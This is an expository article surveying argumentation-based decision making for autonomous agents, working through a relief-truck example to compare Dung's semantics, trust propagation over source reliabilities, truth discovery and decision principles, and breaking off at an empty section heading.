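# Argumentation-based decision making for autonomous agents under conflicting information and limited resources

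## The choice an agent faces and the basic tools of formal argumentation

Argumentation-based decision making is a branch of artificial intelligence that treats a choice as the outcome of a debate. A program collects the reasons for and against each option, records which reasons are objections to which others, and applies a fixed rule to determine which reasons survive the objections. It then chooses an option based on the surviving reasons. Researchers have used the approach in medical decision aids, in negotiation between software agents and in tools that advise people. Its main attractions are that it still works with incomplete or contradictory information and that it leaves a record of why the program chose as it did.

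### The decision problem

The agent must choose exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive actions, called options. Its goals make some outcomes more valuable to it than others. Its information about the world is incomplete and contradictory. Its actions must also stay within a budget, which is a limit on the use of some resource. In the simplest case, the budget covers a single option.

We will use one example throughout. A relief agent has one truckload of supplies and two places that need it, North and South. On a scale from 0 to 1, delivery to North is worth 0.7 if the truck gets there, and delivery to South is worth 0.5. The road to South is certainly open, but the road to North crosses a bridge. A satellite service reports that the bridge is down, while a driver reports that it is open. The agent gives each source a reliability, which is a number for how far it trusts that source. The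 satellite service has a reliability of 0.6 and the driver 0.8.

The standard answer to such problems is to maximise expected utility. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (Fox and Krause, 2013) quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley's three steps: express the uncertainties as probabilities, describe the consequences by utilities, and take the decision with the greatest expected utility. The expected utility of an option a is EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s), where P(s) is the probability of state s and U(a, s) is the utility of taking a in that state. In the truck case, the bridge is either open or down. If p is the probability that it is open, and a truck that has to turn back delivers nothing of value, then EU(North) = 0.7p and EU(South) = 0.5, so North is the better choice when p exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. The agent knows the utilities but not p. The figures 0.6 and 0.8 describe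 the sources, and to derive p from them the agent would need further assumptions, for instance about how often bridges fail and whether the two sources err independently.

Most criticism of the standard answer concerns the inputs it requires. Amgoud and Prade (2007), in *Practical reasoning as a generalized decision making problem*, object that it reduces the problem to a probability distribution and a utility function, and hides the desires and the feasibility of actions behind them. Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias, in *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding*, give the example of a robot on a mission in a remote area, where information may be missing, preferences may change, and someone may later want to know why the robot acted as it did. Amgoud and Vesic (2012), in *Revising option status in argument-based decision systems*, add that most classical approaches assume consistent information,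 which the relief agent lacks. These objections do not show that an agent with sound probabilities and utilities should do anything other than maximise expected utility, and the formula remains a useful test of what other methods recommend.

### How argumentation entered decision making

The alternative began in medical software around 1990, when John Fox, Paul Krause and their colleagues at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London were building decision aids for doctors. They wanted a theory that could work without numbers when none were available. Fox and Krause set it out in a paper developed from a keynote address of March 1991 (the online copy is dated 2013). They doubted that anyone could put an objective figure on the utility of life, death or pain. They also pointed out that a drug may be better than surgery in some respects and worse in others, with no obvious common scale for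 comparing them.

They also cite an earlier study that compared a Bayesian program with a set of if-then rules on the records of about 400 patients, each with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. Both were right about 70% of the time, but the rules needed only half of the symptom data. Because the study covered diagnosis among five candidates, it gives only modest support to a general theory of action. In a second study they cite, however, a purely symbolic system behaved differently from a probabilistic one on uncommon diagnoses, those with a prior probability of 0.03 or less.

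Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (2013), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, a 1993 paper that also went online much later, gave the idea a logical form. In their system, an argument consists of a sentence, the grounds for it, and a sign that expresses how much confidence the grounds warrant. The database may contain contradictions, which Fox and colleagues thought highly desirable because people in medicine and science often have reasons on both sides. To resolve conflicts, they allowed one argument to defeat another only if the defeating argument was itself undefeated. This condition is sensible but recursive, since each argument's status depends on the status of the arguments that could defeat it, and these dependencies can form a circle.

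Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a general treatment of such recursion. He ignored the content of arguments and considered only which arguments attack which. He showed that several nonmonotonic logics (logics in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion) and certain solutions in game theory are special cases of one theory. Dung granted that no formal proof could establish that his definitions were the right ones and that only convincing examples could support them, so he offered these special cases as his examples.

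Researchers were slow to combine the two lines of work. *Using arguments for making decisions (2012)*, originally from 2004, found few formal proposals for choosing by argument and named only work by Fox and Parsons and by Bonet and Geffner. Five years later, *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions (2009)* presented what it called "the first general and abstract argument-based framework for decision making". A timeline of the field in Toni's *Explaining rational decision making by arguing* (2017) traces decision making as a separate strand, from Fox, Krause and Ambler to that 2009 framework.

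### Arguments, attacks and extensions

An argument is a reason, built from information or goals, for a claim about the world or for an option. A factual argument concludes that something is the case. A practical argument concludes that the agent should or should not take an option. An attack is a directed relation between two arguments, where the first is an objection to the second. An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R ⊆ A × A is the set of attacks. It forms a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows.

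The relief agent has four arguments.

| Name | Argument | Kind | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | The satellite service reports that the bridge is down, so it is down | factual | open, North |
| open | The driver reports that the bridge is open, so it is open | factual | down |
| North | Delivery to North is worth 0.7, so send the truck there | practical | South |
| South | Delivery to South is worth 0.5, so send the truck there | practical | North |

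The reports attack each other because they contradict each other, and the options attack each other because there is only one truck. "Down" attacks "North" because the argument for going North depends on the truck being able to cross.

A semantics is a rule that determines from the graph which sets of arguments the agent may accept together. Each such set is called an extension. Dung builds his semantics from two notions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member. A set S defends an argument a if, for every argument b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b. Dung calls a conflict-free set admissible if it defends all of its own members, which means an agent can hold it against every objection in the graph.

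The grounded extension is the most cautious position of this kind. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set, apply F, apply F again to the result, and stop when nothing changes. In a finite graph this procedure always ends, and it ends at the smallest set for which F(S) = S. Suppose that the driver has not yet reported, so that the agent has only "down", "North" and "South":

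1. F(∅) = {down}. Nothing attacks "down", so it needs no defence. The other two arguments have attackers that the empty set cannot answer.
2. F({down}) = {down, South}. The only attacker of "South" is "North", and "down" attacks "North".
3. F({down, South}) = {down, South}. Nothing new comes in, and the computation stops.

Under grounded semantics, an argument is accepted if it belongs to the grounded extension, rejected if the extension attacks it, and undecided otherwise. The agent accepts that the bridge is down, accepts going South and rejects going North.

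The driver's report then adds a fourth argument, "open", to the graph. "Open" and "down" attack each other. Every argument now has at least one attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the computation stops at once. The grounded extension is empty, and all four arguments are undecided, including "South", although nobody has questioned the road to South. The agent had accepted "South" because its rival was defeated by "down", which is now in dispute.

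A bolder agent can use preferred extensions. A preferred extension is an admissible set that the agent cannot enlarge without making it inadmissible. The truck graph has three conflict-free pairs and no larger conflict-free set, so the search is short:

- {down, South}. "Open" attacks "down", which attacks it back. "North" attacks "South", and both members of the pair attack "North".
- {open, North}. "Down" attacks both members, and "open" answers it. "South" attacks "North", which attacks it back.
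- {open, South}. "Down" attacks "open" and "North" attacks "South", and each target answers for itself.

All three pairs are admissible and hence preferred. No other set is preferred, because every remaining conflict-free set is part of one of these pairs. "North" by itself, for example, is not admissible. It defends itself against "South", but only "open" defends it against "down".

A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The three pairs also meet this stricter condition, but some frameworks have no stable extension. The smallest example is a single argument that attacks itself, where the only preferred extension is the empty set, which does not attack that argument. Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred extension and that every stable extension is preferred. He does not consider the lack of a stable extension a fault in the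 framework, since some economically meaningful games also lack a stable solution.

He also proves that if no infinite chain of attackers exists, which in a finite graph means that the attacks form no cycles, the framework has exactly one extension that is grounded, preferred and stable at once. The choice of semantics can therefore matter only when there are cycles. The relief agent's trouble comes from two cycles in the truck graph, one between the reports and one between the options.

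The graph alone therefore does not decide between North and South. Grounded semantics accepts neither option, and preferred semantics permits both. South appears in two of the three preferred extensions and North in only one, but the definitions give extensions no weights, and there is no reason to treat them as votes. Amgoud and Vesic call an option "negotiable" if no argument for it belongs to every extension but at least one belongs to some extension. They rank options by category, so North and South, which are both negotiable under preferred semantics, rank equally.

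### Why facts may attack options but not the reverse

The table contains an arrow from "down" to "North" but none in the other direction. Researchers usually call factual arguments epistemic, and their rule is that practical arguments never attack them. Amgoud and Vesic explain that epistemic arguments can attack practical ones because they support or undermine the beliefs on which practical arguments rest. They forbid the reverse to prevent wishful thinking, in which an agent decides by what would be pleasant to imagine and ignores the evidence.

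Before the driver's report, the agent's only information is that the bridge is down. If the forbidden attack from "North" to "down" were added at that point, "North" would defend itself against both of its attackers, and {North} would become a preferred extension. The agent could then send its truck to a bridge that its only source calls impassable, dismissing that source only because a delivery to North would be valuable.

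In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken constructs arguments so that no inference leads from a practical premise to a factual conclusion. He considers an apparent counterexample from Trevor Bench-Capon, in which a fact seems to follow from a goal: John tends to achieve his goals, and one of his goals is to finish his paper, so he will finish it. Prakken replies that the premise is an observer's belief that John has adopted the goal, and that such a belief is itself factual. The reply seems right, and it shows that the restriction is narrow. An agent may reason about anyone's goals as facts, including its own, but it may not treat the appeal of an outcome as evidence.

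The two kinds of argument also differ in how an agent should respond to a tie. In Prakken's example, John has promised to give a talk in a remote town. One friend tells him about a train on which he could work, and another warns him of a railway strike, which the first does not believe in. John has no reason to trust either friend more. For Prakken, whether there is a strike is a matter of fact, so the rational response is to investigate, say by phoning the railway company, and not to rely on the train in the meantime. When two actions are equally good, there is no such fact to discover, and John may pick either.

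He turns this into a hybrid semantics that is cautious about facts and permissive about options. He first computes the grounded extension of the whole graph, then deletes every argument attacked by a factual argument that the grounded extension does not attack, and finally takes the preferred extensions of what is left. In the truck graph the grounded extension is empty, so "down" and "open" eliminate each other, "down" also eliminates "North", only "South" remains, and the agent goes South. The graph is unchanged, so the decision comes from the added rule that disputed facts count against any option that depends on them.

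That rule is open to dispute. Bench-Capon objected that an agent whose every option rests on disputed facts could not rationally do anything. The relief agent avoids this problem only because the road to South is beyond doubt. Prakken concedes that decision theory may work better where precise probabilities and utilities are available, though he notes that John would still have to reason about whether the train will run. Baroni and Giacomin (2018), in *Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation*, consider a case where the train is strictly better than the car or the bus, so that it attacks them and they do not attack it. The hybrid rule deletes the train because of the possible strike, so John must choose between the car and the bus. They prefer a method that leaves all three undecided, because the best option may still turn out to be available.

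Their method would have a similar effect on the relief agent if North's higher value meant that "North" attacked "South" but not the reverse. The hybrid rule would still send the truck South, while their method would leave both options undecided. An undecided result is useless to an agent that must dispatch the truck at once, but an agent with time to check the bridge has good reason to prefer it. However, both methods treat the two reports equally, although the agent trusts the driver more than the satellite service and could use that difference to break the tie.

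## Weighing conflicting reports by the reliability of their sources

The driver has a reliability of 0.8 and the satellite service 0.6. To break the tie between them, the relief agent needs a way to work out such numbers, often for sources it has never dealt with, and a rule for how a difference in reliability affects the attacks in the graph. In *Argumentation-based reasoning in agents with varying degrees of trust*, Parsons, Tang and colleagues (2011) provide both in a single pipeline, which starts from agents' ratings of their acquaintances and ends with a set of accepted arguments. They deliberately leave the operation at each step open, then compare the alternatives.

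### From ratings of acquaintances to belief in a report

The pipeline begins with a trust network, a directed graph whose nodes are agents. An arrow from agent i to agent j carries a number tr(i, j) between 0 (no trust) and 1 (the greatest possible trust). If no arrow leads from i to j but a path does, agent i derives its trust in j by combining the values along the path:

tr(i, j) = tr(i, k₁) ⊗ tr(k₁, k₂) ⊗ … ⊗ tr(kₙ, j)

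The symbol ⊗ stands for an operation such as minimum or multiplication. When two paths to j give the values t′ and t″, the agent merges them into t′ ⊕ t″, where ⊕ may be maximum, average or addition.

Suppose the relief agent has never worked with the driver. It trusts the regional office at 0.9, and the office trusts the driver at 0.8. It also trusts a mechanic at 0.7, and the mechanic trusts the driver at 0.6.

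| Along each path | Via the office | Via the mechanic | Merged by maximum | Merged by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Multiplication | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Three of the four merged values for the driver are above the satellite service's 0.6, and the fourth is below it. The choice of operation therefore decides which report prevails. Addition would give 1.4 or 1.14, both off the scale, so an agent that adds must also cap or rescale the result.

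All of this assumes that trust passes along a path. In *Using argumentation to reason about trust and belief*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2011) grant that it does so only under certain conditions, and they confine their model to situations where the assumption is reasonable. It may fail, for example, if the office rates the driver highly for punctuality, which is poor evidence that the driver's reports about bridges are reliable.

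The remaining steps turn trust in a source into the strength of an argument. If source j reports p, the agent's belief in p is bel(p) = tr(i, j) × c, where c is a scaling factor of at most 1. An argument consists of a conclusion and a minimal, consistent set of premises that entails it. The agent's belief in an argument is again the minimum or product of its beliefs in the premises, and the agent ranks arguments by this value. If c = 1 and trust is combined by minimum along each path and maximum across paths, the agent's belief in "open" is 0.8 and its belief in "down" is 0.6.

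### What the operations should guarantee

Parsons and colleagues gather from the literature several properties that these steps might have and prove which operations deliver them.

| Step | Operation | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along a path | Minimum or multiplication | Trust never exceeds the weakest link; extending a path never raises trust | A longer path never gives more trust than a shorter one elsewhere |
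| Along a path | Inverse of path length | Both properties about length | Trust never exceeds the weakest link |
| Across paths | Maximum | The result is at least, and at most, the best path's value | |
| Across paths | Addition | At least the best path's value | At most the best path's value |
| Across paths | Average | At most the best path's value | At least the best path's value |
| Within an argument | Minimum or multiplication | Belief never exceeds the weakest premise; adding premises never raises belief | An argument with more premises never has more belief than one with fewer |
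| Within an argument | Inverse of the number of premises | Both properties about size | Belief never exceeds the weakest premise |

No choice of operations satisfies every property, but some of the properties have little value. One of them makes trust depend only on the length of a path, so a path of very strong links yields less trust than a slightly shorter path of very weak links. The two properties for parallel paths reflect a disagreement about how to combine evidence, which Parsons and colleagues illustrate with letters of recommendation. Two letters that call a student excellent should count for no less than one, which is a reason not to average. A pile of letters that call a student mediocre should not outweigh a couple that call the student very good, which is a reason not to add. Only taking the maximum satisfies both properties, and it does so by ignoring every path except the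 best.

The main requirement is that one argument should be stronger than another only if its sources are more trustworthy. A less trusted source then cannot overturn a conclusion that the agent has accepted from a more trusted one. Taking the minimum of the premises' trust values meets this requirement. Multiplying them does not, because two sources with a trust of 0.8 each give an argument a strength of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which loses to an argument that rests on one source with a trust of 0.7. Whether this is a fault depends on what the numbers mean. If they are probabilities of independent claims, 0.64 is the correct probability that both premises are true, and the agent is right to prefer the single premise. If they only rank sources, the product has no such meaning.

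Taken literally, the requirement compares every source of one argument with every source of the other, and even using the minimum rating can violate it. Under the minimum, an argument from sources rated 0.9 and 0.7 beats one from sources rated 0.8 and 0.6, although 0.7 is less than 0.8. The result still holds if each argument counts as no more trustworthy than its least trusted source.

The agent's own beliefs can also let a less trusted source prevail. Suppose the driver saw the bridge open this morning and the agent adds a rule of thumb, believed at 0.5, that a bridge open in the morning stays open all day. Taking the minimum gives the combined argument a belief of only 0.5, so the satellite service's 0.6 prevails over the more trusted driver. Parsons and colleagues prevent this by setting c to the agent's lowest belief in anything it holds itself. The driver's report then counts for 0.8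 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the satellite's for 0.3, so the more trusted source prevails again. With this setting, however, no report can outrank anything the agent already believes. A hunch at 0.5 that the bridge is down would defeat the driver's report, which would defeat the hunch if c were 1.

They also consider a stricter ranking, in which one argument is stronger than another only if the agent both believes it more and trusts its sources more. Multiplication works under this ranking, but many pairs of arguments are incomparable, and the agent cannot resolve a conflict between two arguments it cannot rank.

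### How a ranking turns attacks into defeats

An attack is a defeat unless the argument under attack is strictly stronger than its attacker. In a tie, the attack succeeds. The agent keeps the defeats, drops the attacks that fail and computes the grounded extension of what is left. In the truck graph, it ranks only the two reports for now and leaves the attacks on the options as they are. The attack from "open" on "down" succeeds, because 0.8 exceeds 0.6, and the attack in the other direction fails:

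1. F(∅) = {open}. Nothing defeats "open" any longer, while every other argument still has a defeater.
2. F({open}) = {open}. "Open" defends "North" against "down", but nothing in the set answers the attack from "South" on "North" or the attack from "North" on "South".

The agent accepts that the bridge is open and rejects the claim that it is down, yet both options stay undecided. If instead the satellite service had a reliability of 0.8 and the driver 0.6, the first step would give {down} and the second {down, South}, so the agent would go South. The outcomes differ because factual arguments in this graph can only attack an option. A reliable report that the bridge is down removes North, but a reliable report that it is open only removes an objection to North, which leaves the agent with two feasible options and no ranking of them.

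Dropping failed attacks is safe when two arguments attack each other, since the stronger one still defeats the weaker. When only one argument attacks the other, dropping that attack can let the agent accept both. Suppose the agent applies its ranking to the whole graph before the driver has reported, and compares the satellite's reliability of 0.6 with North's value of 0.7. The attack from "down" on "North" then fails. So does the attack from "South", which has a value of only 0.5. The agent now accepts both "down" and "North" and sends its truck to a bridge it believes to be impassable.

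One known repair reverses a failed attack, so that the stronger argument attacks the weaker. It does not work here, because it would make "North" attack "down", and practical arguments may not attack factual ones. Instead, the agent should never compare a reliability with a value, and a factual argument's attack on a practical one should succeed however the two are ranked.

Contradictions can also arise among factual arguments alone. Suppose that a source with a trust of 0.7 reports that the bridge is open. Two other sources, each with a trust of 0.8, report that the river is above two metres and that the bridge closes whenever the river is that high. Multiplying the trust values gives the argument that the bridge is closed a belief of 0.64, so its attack on the 0.7 report fails. The natural counter-argument combines the 0.7 report with one of the 0.8 reports to conclude that the other is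 false, but its belief is only 0.56, so it fails too. With no successful attack, the agent accepts both that the bridge is open and that it is closed.

Reversing the failed attack makes the agent reject the argument for "closed". But the agent still accepts each of the two river reports, which cannot both be true if the bridge is open. Another repair is to use defeats only to decide which arguments have a defence, and check for conflict using the original attacks. This keeps "open" and "closed" out of the same extension, but the agent can no longer use the ranking to choose between them.

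Taking the minimum works better here, because the argument for "closed" then has a belief of 0.8 and defeats the 0.7 report. If the report that the bridge is open had a trust of 0.9 instead, the agent would accept it and leave both river reports undecided. This is sensible because the river reports are equally reliable and one of them must be wrong.

### Many weak sources and copied reports

A drawback of using minimum and maximum is that they ignore how many sources agree. If ten sources with a reliability of 0.6 report the bridge down, the driver's argument still defeats each of theirs separately, and the agent accepts that the bridge is open. Parsons and colleagues treat this as protection, and prove that, for an agent that is certain of its own knowledge, sources below a trust threshold cannot change the status of any argument with a belief above that threshold. This guarantee is valuable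 when one adversary can create many false identities, but the method discards good evidence when the ten sources are separate, honest observers.

*Argumentation-Based Reasoning Using Preferences over Sources of Information* (Melo, Panisson and Bordini, 2016) describes credulous and sceptical agents. A credulous agent believes a report as much as it trusts the report's best source. A sceptical agent adds up its trust in all the sources that assert the report and divides by the total number of sources on both sides. With two sources at 0.6 for "down" and one at 0.8 for "open", "down" scores 1.2/3 = 0.4 and "open" scores 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. Because both sides have the same divisor, the side with the larger total always wins, and nine sources with a trust of only 0.1 would outweigh one at 0.8. The credulous agent also gives an argument the trust value of its best premise, so an argument can score highly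 even if another premise comes from a worthless source.

Truth discovery algorithms, which database researchers developed to reconcile conflicting websites, can also let several less reliable sources outweigh a more reliable one. An early example, *TruthFinder*, estimates the probability that a claim is wrong by multiplying together the values of 1 − T for its sources, where T is a source's trustworthiness (*Truth Discovery Algorithms*, 2014). Two sources with a trustworthiness of 0.6 give an error probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is lower than the driver's 0.2.

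Probability theory gives a standard for comparison. Suppose a source's reliability is the probability that it reports correctly, whether the bridge is open or down. Suppose also that the sources err independently and that the bridge was initially equally likely to be open or down. A source at 0.8 then multiplies the odds in favour of its report by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a source at 0.6 multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Three agreeing sources at 0.6 multiply the odds by about 3.4, and four by about 5.1.

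| Method | Reports at 0.6 needed to outweigh one at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Ranking single arguments, or the credulous agent | No number is enough |
| Sceptical agent | 2 |
| *TruthFinder*'s product | 2 |
| Probability, under the assumptions above | 4 |

Under the same assumptions, a source with a reliability of 0.5 should get no weight, because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. However, both the sceptical sum and the product give it some weight.

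An agent that reduces each report to "accepted" or "rejected" also loses information that can change its decision. With one report on each side, the odds that the bridge is open are 4 to 1.5, a probability of about 0.73. Delivery to North then has an expected utility of about 0.51, slightly better than South's 0.5. A second report of "down" at 0.6 lowers the probability to 0.64 and North's expected utility to about 0.45, so the agent should now go South even though the bridge is probably open. An agent that ranks single arguments accepts "open" in both cases and keeps no record of how strong the opposing evidence was.

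Weighing reports by reliability requires a way to estimate how reliable each source is. Singleton (2020), in *On the Link Between Truth Discovery and Bipolar Abstract Argumentation*, describes truth discovery, in which a source's trustworthiness depends on how believable its claims are, and vice versa. Singleton links this method to bipolar argumentation, in which arguments can support as well as attack one another. *TruthFinder* calculates a source's trustworthiness as the average confidence in its claims, and recalculates trust and confidence until the trust values hardly change. Rizzo, Dondio and Longo (2020), in *Exploring the potential of defeasible argumentation*, instead encode a human reasoner's knowledge in argument-based models that infer trustworthiness from Wikipedia data.

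Copied claims can mislead any method that adds sources up. Suppose that three websites copy the satellite bulletin and that all four sources start with a trust of 0.6. *TruthFinder*'s basic product puts the probability of error at 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026, although only one instrument has observed the bridge. If the websites publish nothing else, copying the bulletin raises their trustworthiness to about 0.97 in the next round.

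*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explicitly distinguishes dependent from independent evidence in assurance arguments, which set out why a system is fit for use. It combines independent evidence by cumulative fusion, which raises confidence, and dependent evidence by averaging fusion. Averaging four identical assessments returns the same assessment, so duplicates do not raise confidence. Someone must still determine which evidence is dependent. If the four assessments were independent but wrongly classified as dependent, averaging them would waste three genuine observations.

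Records of where claims come from would help an agent detect when two arguments rest on the same data. In *Symposium* (2026), a system for communities of AI scientist agents, each argument must link its assertions to published evidence or to an assertion from an earlier argument, whose verdict the citing agent thereby accepts. An agent could follow these links back to shared data, but it would still have to judge how reliable the data are, and it could not detect copying that happened before anyone entered the evidence.

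### Arguing about the source itself

A reliability of 0.8 summarises the driver's general record and cannot represent a reason to doubt this particular report. If the agent learns that the driver never reached the bridge today, it should disregard the report but still trust the driver about other roads.

*Argument Schemes for Reasoning about Trust* (Parsons, Atkinson and colleagues, 2014) treats trust as a conclusion that itself needs reasons. It catalogues argument schemes, which are recurring patterns of plausible but fallible reasoning, each with critical questions for testing its assumptions. An agent may trust a source because of direct or indirect experience, expertise, authority, reputation, good character, how much the source has to lose by lying, the behaviour of most members of its group, or shared goals or beliefs, or for reasons of prudence or pragmatism.

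The distinctions matter because the schemes fail in different circumstances. A crowded restaurant is indirect evidence of good food, but the crowd may have come for a famous DJ. A transit employee is an authority on the subway only while in the job, but one who retires after 40 years of drawing up train schedules is still an expert. Trust based on shared goals ends when the goals diverge, as happened between the United States army and the Northern Alliance in Afghanistan after the fall of the Taliban. A critical question for every scheme is whether the source earned its trust in the same context. For the relief agent, this means asking whether the driver's good record is for reporting on roads or only for delivering cargo safely.

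The schemes of prudence and pragmatism need more caution than the rest. Under prudence, an agent trusts a source because not trusting it would be riskier, as when a traveller late for a meeting asks a stranger for directions. Under pragmatism, it trusts a source because doing so serves its interests. Parsons and colleagues illustrate their schemes with trust in someone to carry out a task. Prudence and pragmatism are reasonable grounds for that kind of trust, but not for believing a report. The relief agent can deliver to North only if the driver is right. If it rated the driver as more reliable for that reason, wishful thinking would enter through the trust values, even though no practical argument attacks a factual one.

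In *A Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust using Argumentation Theory*, Villata, Boella and colleagues represent each source in the graph as an argument of the form "agent i is trustable", without using numerical trust values. A report is unacceptable unless some trustable source supports it. Their example is a murder trial in which seven witnesses make eleven statements about the suspect, his cars and one another. One witness calls another a compulsive liar, which attacks everything the second witness has said. Another objection attacks a single statement without questioning the general trustworthiness of the witness who made it.

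Villata and colleagues separate competence from sincerity by placing an intermediate argument, "the source believes the report", between the source and the content of the report. An attack on sincerity targets this argument, while an attack on competence targets only its support for the content. For example, if the driver earns a bonus for every trip to North, the agent may doubt that the driver believes the bridge is open. If the driver is judging from five kilometres away, the agent may accept that the driver believes this but deny that the belief is good evidence. Either objection removes the support for "open", but in the second case the agent can still expect the driver to set out for the bridge.

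They make such moves possible within Dung's definitions by replacing every attack from a to b with a chain in which a attacks X, X attacks Y, and Y attacks b. X stands for "this attack is inactive" and Y for "this attack is active". When the agent accepts a, it rejects X, accepts Y and still rejects b. But an objection to Y now switches off the attack without disputing a. The ordinary semantics still apply, but the graph is larger.

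In this model, the agent also stops trusting a source once it accepts enough attacks on the source's reports. Ogunniye, Toniolo and Oren, in *A Dynamic Model of Trust in Dialogues*, update trust at the end of each round of a discussion, so a participant caught lying has less weight in later rounds until trust returns. This gives the agent a definite order for evaluating reports and sources when each depends on the other. However, if the agent exposes a lie only after dispatching the truck, the updated trust cannot change that decision.

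### ArgTrust and its users

*ArgTrust* (Parsons, Sklar and colleagues, 2013) demonstrates a program that lets a human decision maker use much of this machinery. The user supplies rules, facts and trust ratings. The program propagates trust through the network, uses the resulting weights to determine which attacks count as defeats, and reports which conclusions hold under grounded semantics.

Their example is a military raid to capture a high-value target in a village. Poor-quality drone images show many campfires, which suggest that enemy fighters, and hence the target, are in the area. This gives an argument for the raid if the mission is safe, which the team assumes by default. A highly trusted reconnaissance team has seen many vehicles, which suggest that there are too many fighters for the mission to be safe. Paid informants say the same, but they have an incentive to invent interesting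 news, so their report carries little weight.

The user can change a rating and see how it affects the conclusions. Parsons and colleagues suggest that there would be a case for proceeding if the drone images were more reliable than the reconnaissance. This is doubtful when an argument's strength is the minimum of its parts' ratings. The campfires and the vehicles both indicate fighters, and the conflict is between the reconnaissance report and the assumption that the mission is safe, which better images would not strengthen. A user can see this in a display of the arguments but not in a single overall score.

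The developers later tested the tool on a decision task that users and the program worked on together. They found that the tool helped participants consider their decisions more carefully than they did without it. The participants may not have made better choices as a result, and a case like the raid can't be used to check this because, according to Parsons and colleagues, it has no clear right answer.

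Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, examined whether people agree with the formal verdicts. They presented formal arguments in plain English and compared people's evaluations with the theory's conclusions. The two matched in most cases, so a user can often be expected to find such a program's verdict natural, even when the trust ratings behind it are wrong.

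## Comparing options by the arguments for and against them

Once the relief agent accepts that the bridge is open, no fact counts against either destination, but the arguments for the two towns still attack each other and both remain undecided. The framework in Amgoud and Prade's *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009) avoids this deadlock in two steps. The agent first builds its arguments and uses a semantics to find the accepted ones. It then compares the options in pairs using a decision principle, a rule that ranks options by their accepted arguments.

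### Accept first, compare afterwards

This division calls for a slightly different graph. In the 2004 version of the method, *Using arguments for making decisions*, only factual arguments attack anything. An argument for North is no objection to an argument for South, since each merely records an advantage of one option. The relief agent therefore deletes the two arrows between "North" and "South". With the driver more reliable than the satellite service, "open" defeats "down", and the grounded extension grows as follows:

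1. F(∅) = {open, South}. Nothing defeats either argument.
2. F({open, South}) = {open, South, North}. "Open" defends "North" against "down".
3. Nothing new comes in, and the computation stops.

Both options now have an accepted argument, so the agent can compare 0.7 with 0.5 and choose North. If the two reports had tied, the extension would have been {South}, and the agent would have chosen South without comparing the options.

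*A unified setting for inference and decision* (Amgoud, 2012; first presented in 2005) explains why the two steps treat facts and options differently. An agent can infer a claim about the world from accepted arguments because the claim is true or false, but it can only rank options against each other because they are neither. Amgoud also proves that adding practical arguments to the graph leaves the inferred facts unchanged, so wishful thinking cannot affect the first step.

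The force of an argument that an option will achieve a goal depends on how certain the agent's beliefs are and how important the goal is. Amgoud suggests using the lower of the two values. On a scale from 0 to 5, an argument with certainty 3 and importance 2 has force 2, so it beats one with certainty 1 and importance 5, which has force 1. So a fairly certain delivery of blankets would outrank a slim chance of saving a hospital. Amgoud concedes that this rule is open to discussion because it gives certainty and importance equal weight.

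### Three classes of decision principle

The 2009 framework classifies decision principles by the arguments they use. A unipolar principle uses only the arguments for each option or only the arguments against it, while a bipolar principle uses both. A non-polar (or non-bipolar) principle merges all the arguments about each option into one overall argument, then compares these overall arguments.

Suppose the relief agent has listed separate reasons instead of giving each town a single value. It has accepted all the reasons and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (vital).

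| Option | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| North | The clinic has run out of medicine (5) | The long return trip ties up the truck for two more days (4) |
| South | The shelter is short of food (4); families need blankets (3) | Part of the load must stand outdoors (1) |

Amgoud gives one unipolar principle for the arguments in favour of an option and another for the arguments against it. Under the first, the agent sorts each option's favourable arguments from strongest to weakest and compares the lists item by item. The option with the stronger argument at the first difference wins, and if one list runs out before any difference appears, the option with the longer list wins. Under the second, the agent sorts and compares the arguments against each option in the same way, but the option with the weaker argument at the first difference wins, or the one with the shorter list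 if no difference appears.

A bipolar rule in *Qualitative Bipolar Decision Rules* counts an argument against one option as an argument for its rival and considers the most important arguments first. This gives North two arguments, rated 5 and 1, and South three, rated 4, 4 and 3. A more cautious bipolar rule would require the winner's strongest supporting argument to be stronger than its rival's, and its strongest objection to be weaker. The simplest non-polar rule subtracts the total of an option's objections from the total of its advantages.

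| Principle | Class | North | South | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest argument for | Unipolar | 5 | 4 | North |
| Weakest main objection | Unipolar | 4 | 1 | South |
| Objections count for the rival | Bipolar | 5 | 4 | North |
| Must win on both sides | Bipolar | 5 for, 4 against | 4 for, 1 against | None |
| Total for minus total against | Non-polar | 1 | 6 | South |

The same accepted arguments can therefore support North, South or neither, depending on the principle used to compare them. That principle, not the semantics, determines how much a drawback matters. If the long return trip were replaced by a likely ambush ranked 5, comparing only the arguments in favour would still send the truck North. Under the rule that counts objections to one option as support for its rival, the strongest argument on each side would be ranked 5, so North would no longer have the advantage on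 that basis.

The non-polar result has a different weakness: it treats ranks as quantities. If the agent gave the medicine a 20 instead of a 5, the order of the reasons would not change, but North's total would rise to 16 and North would win. The other four results depend only on the order, so they suit an agent that can say which reason is more important but not by how much. An agent with more options must also check whether its pairwise comparisons are consistent.

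### Pessimistic and optimistic choice

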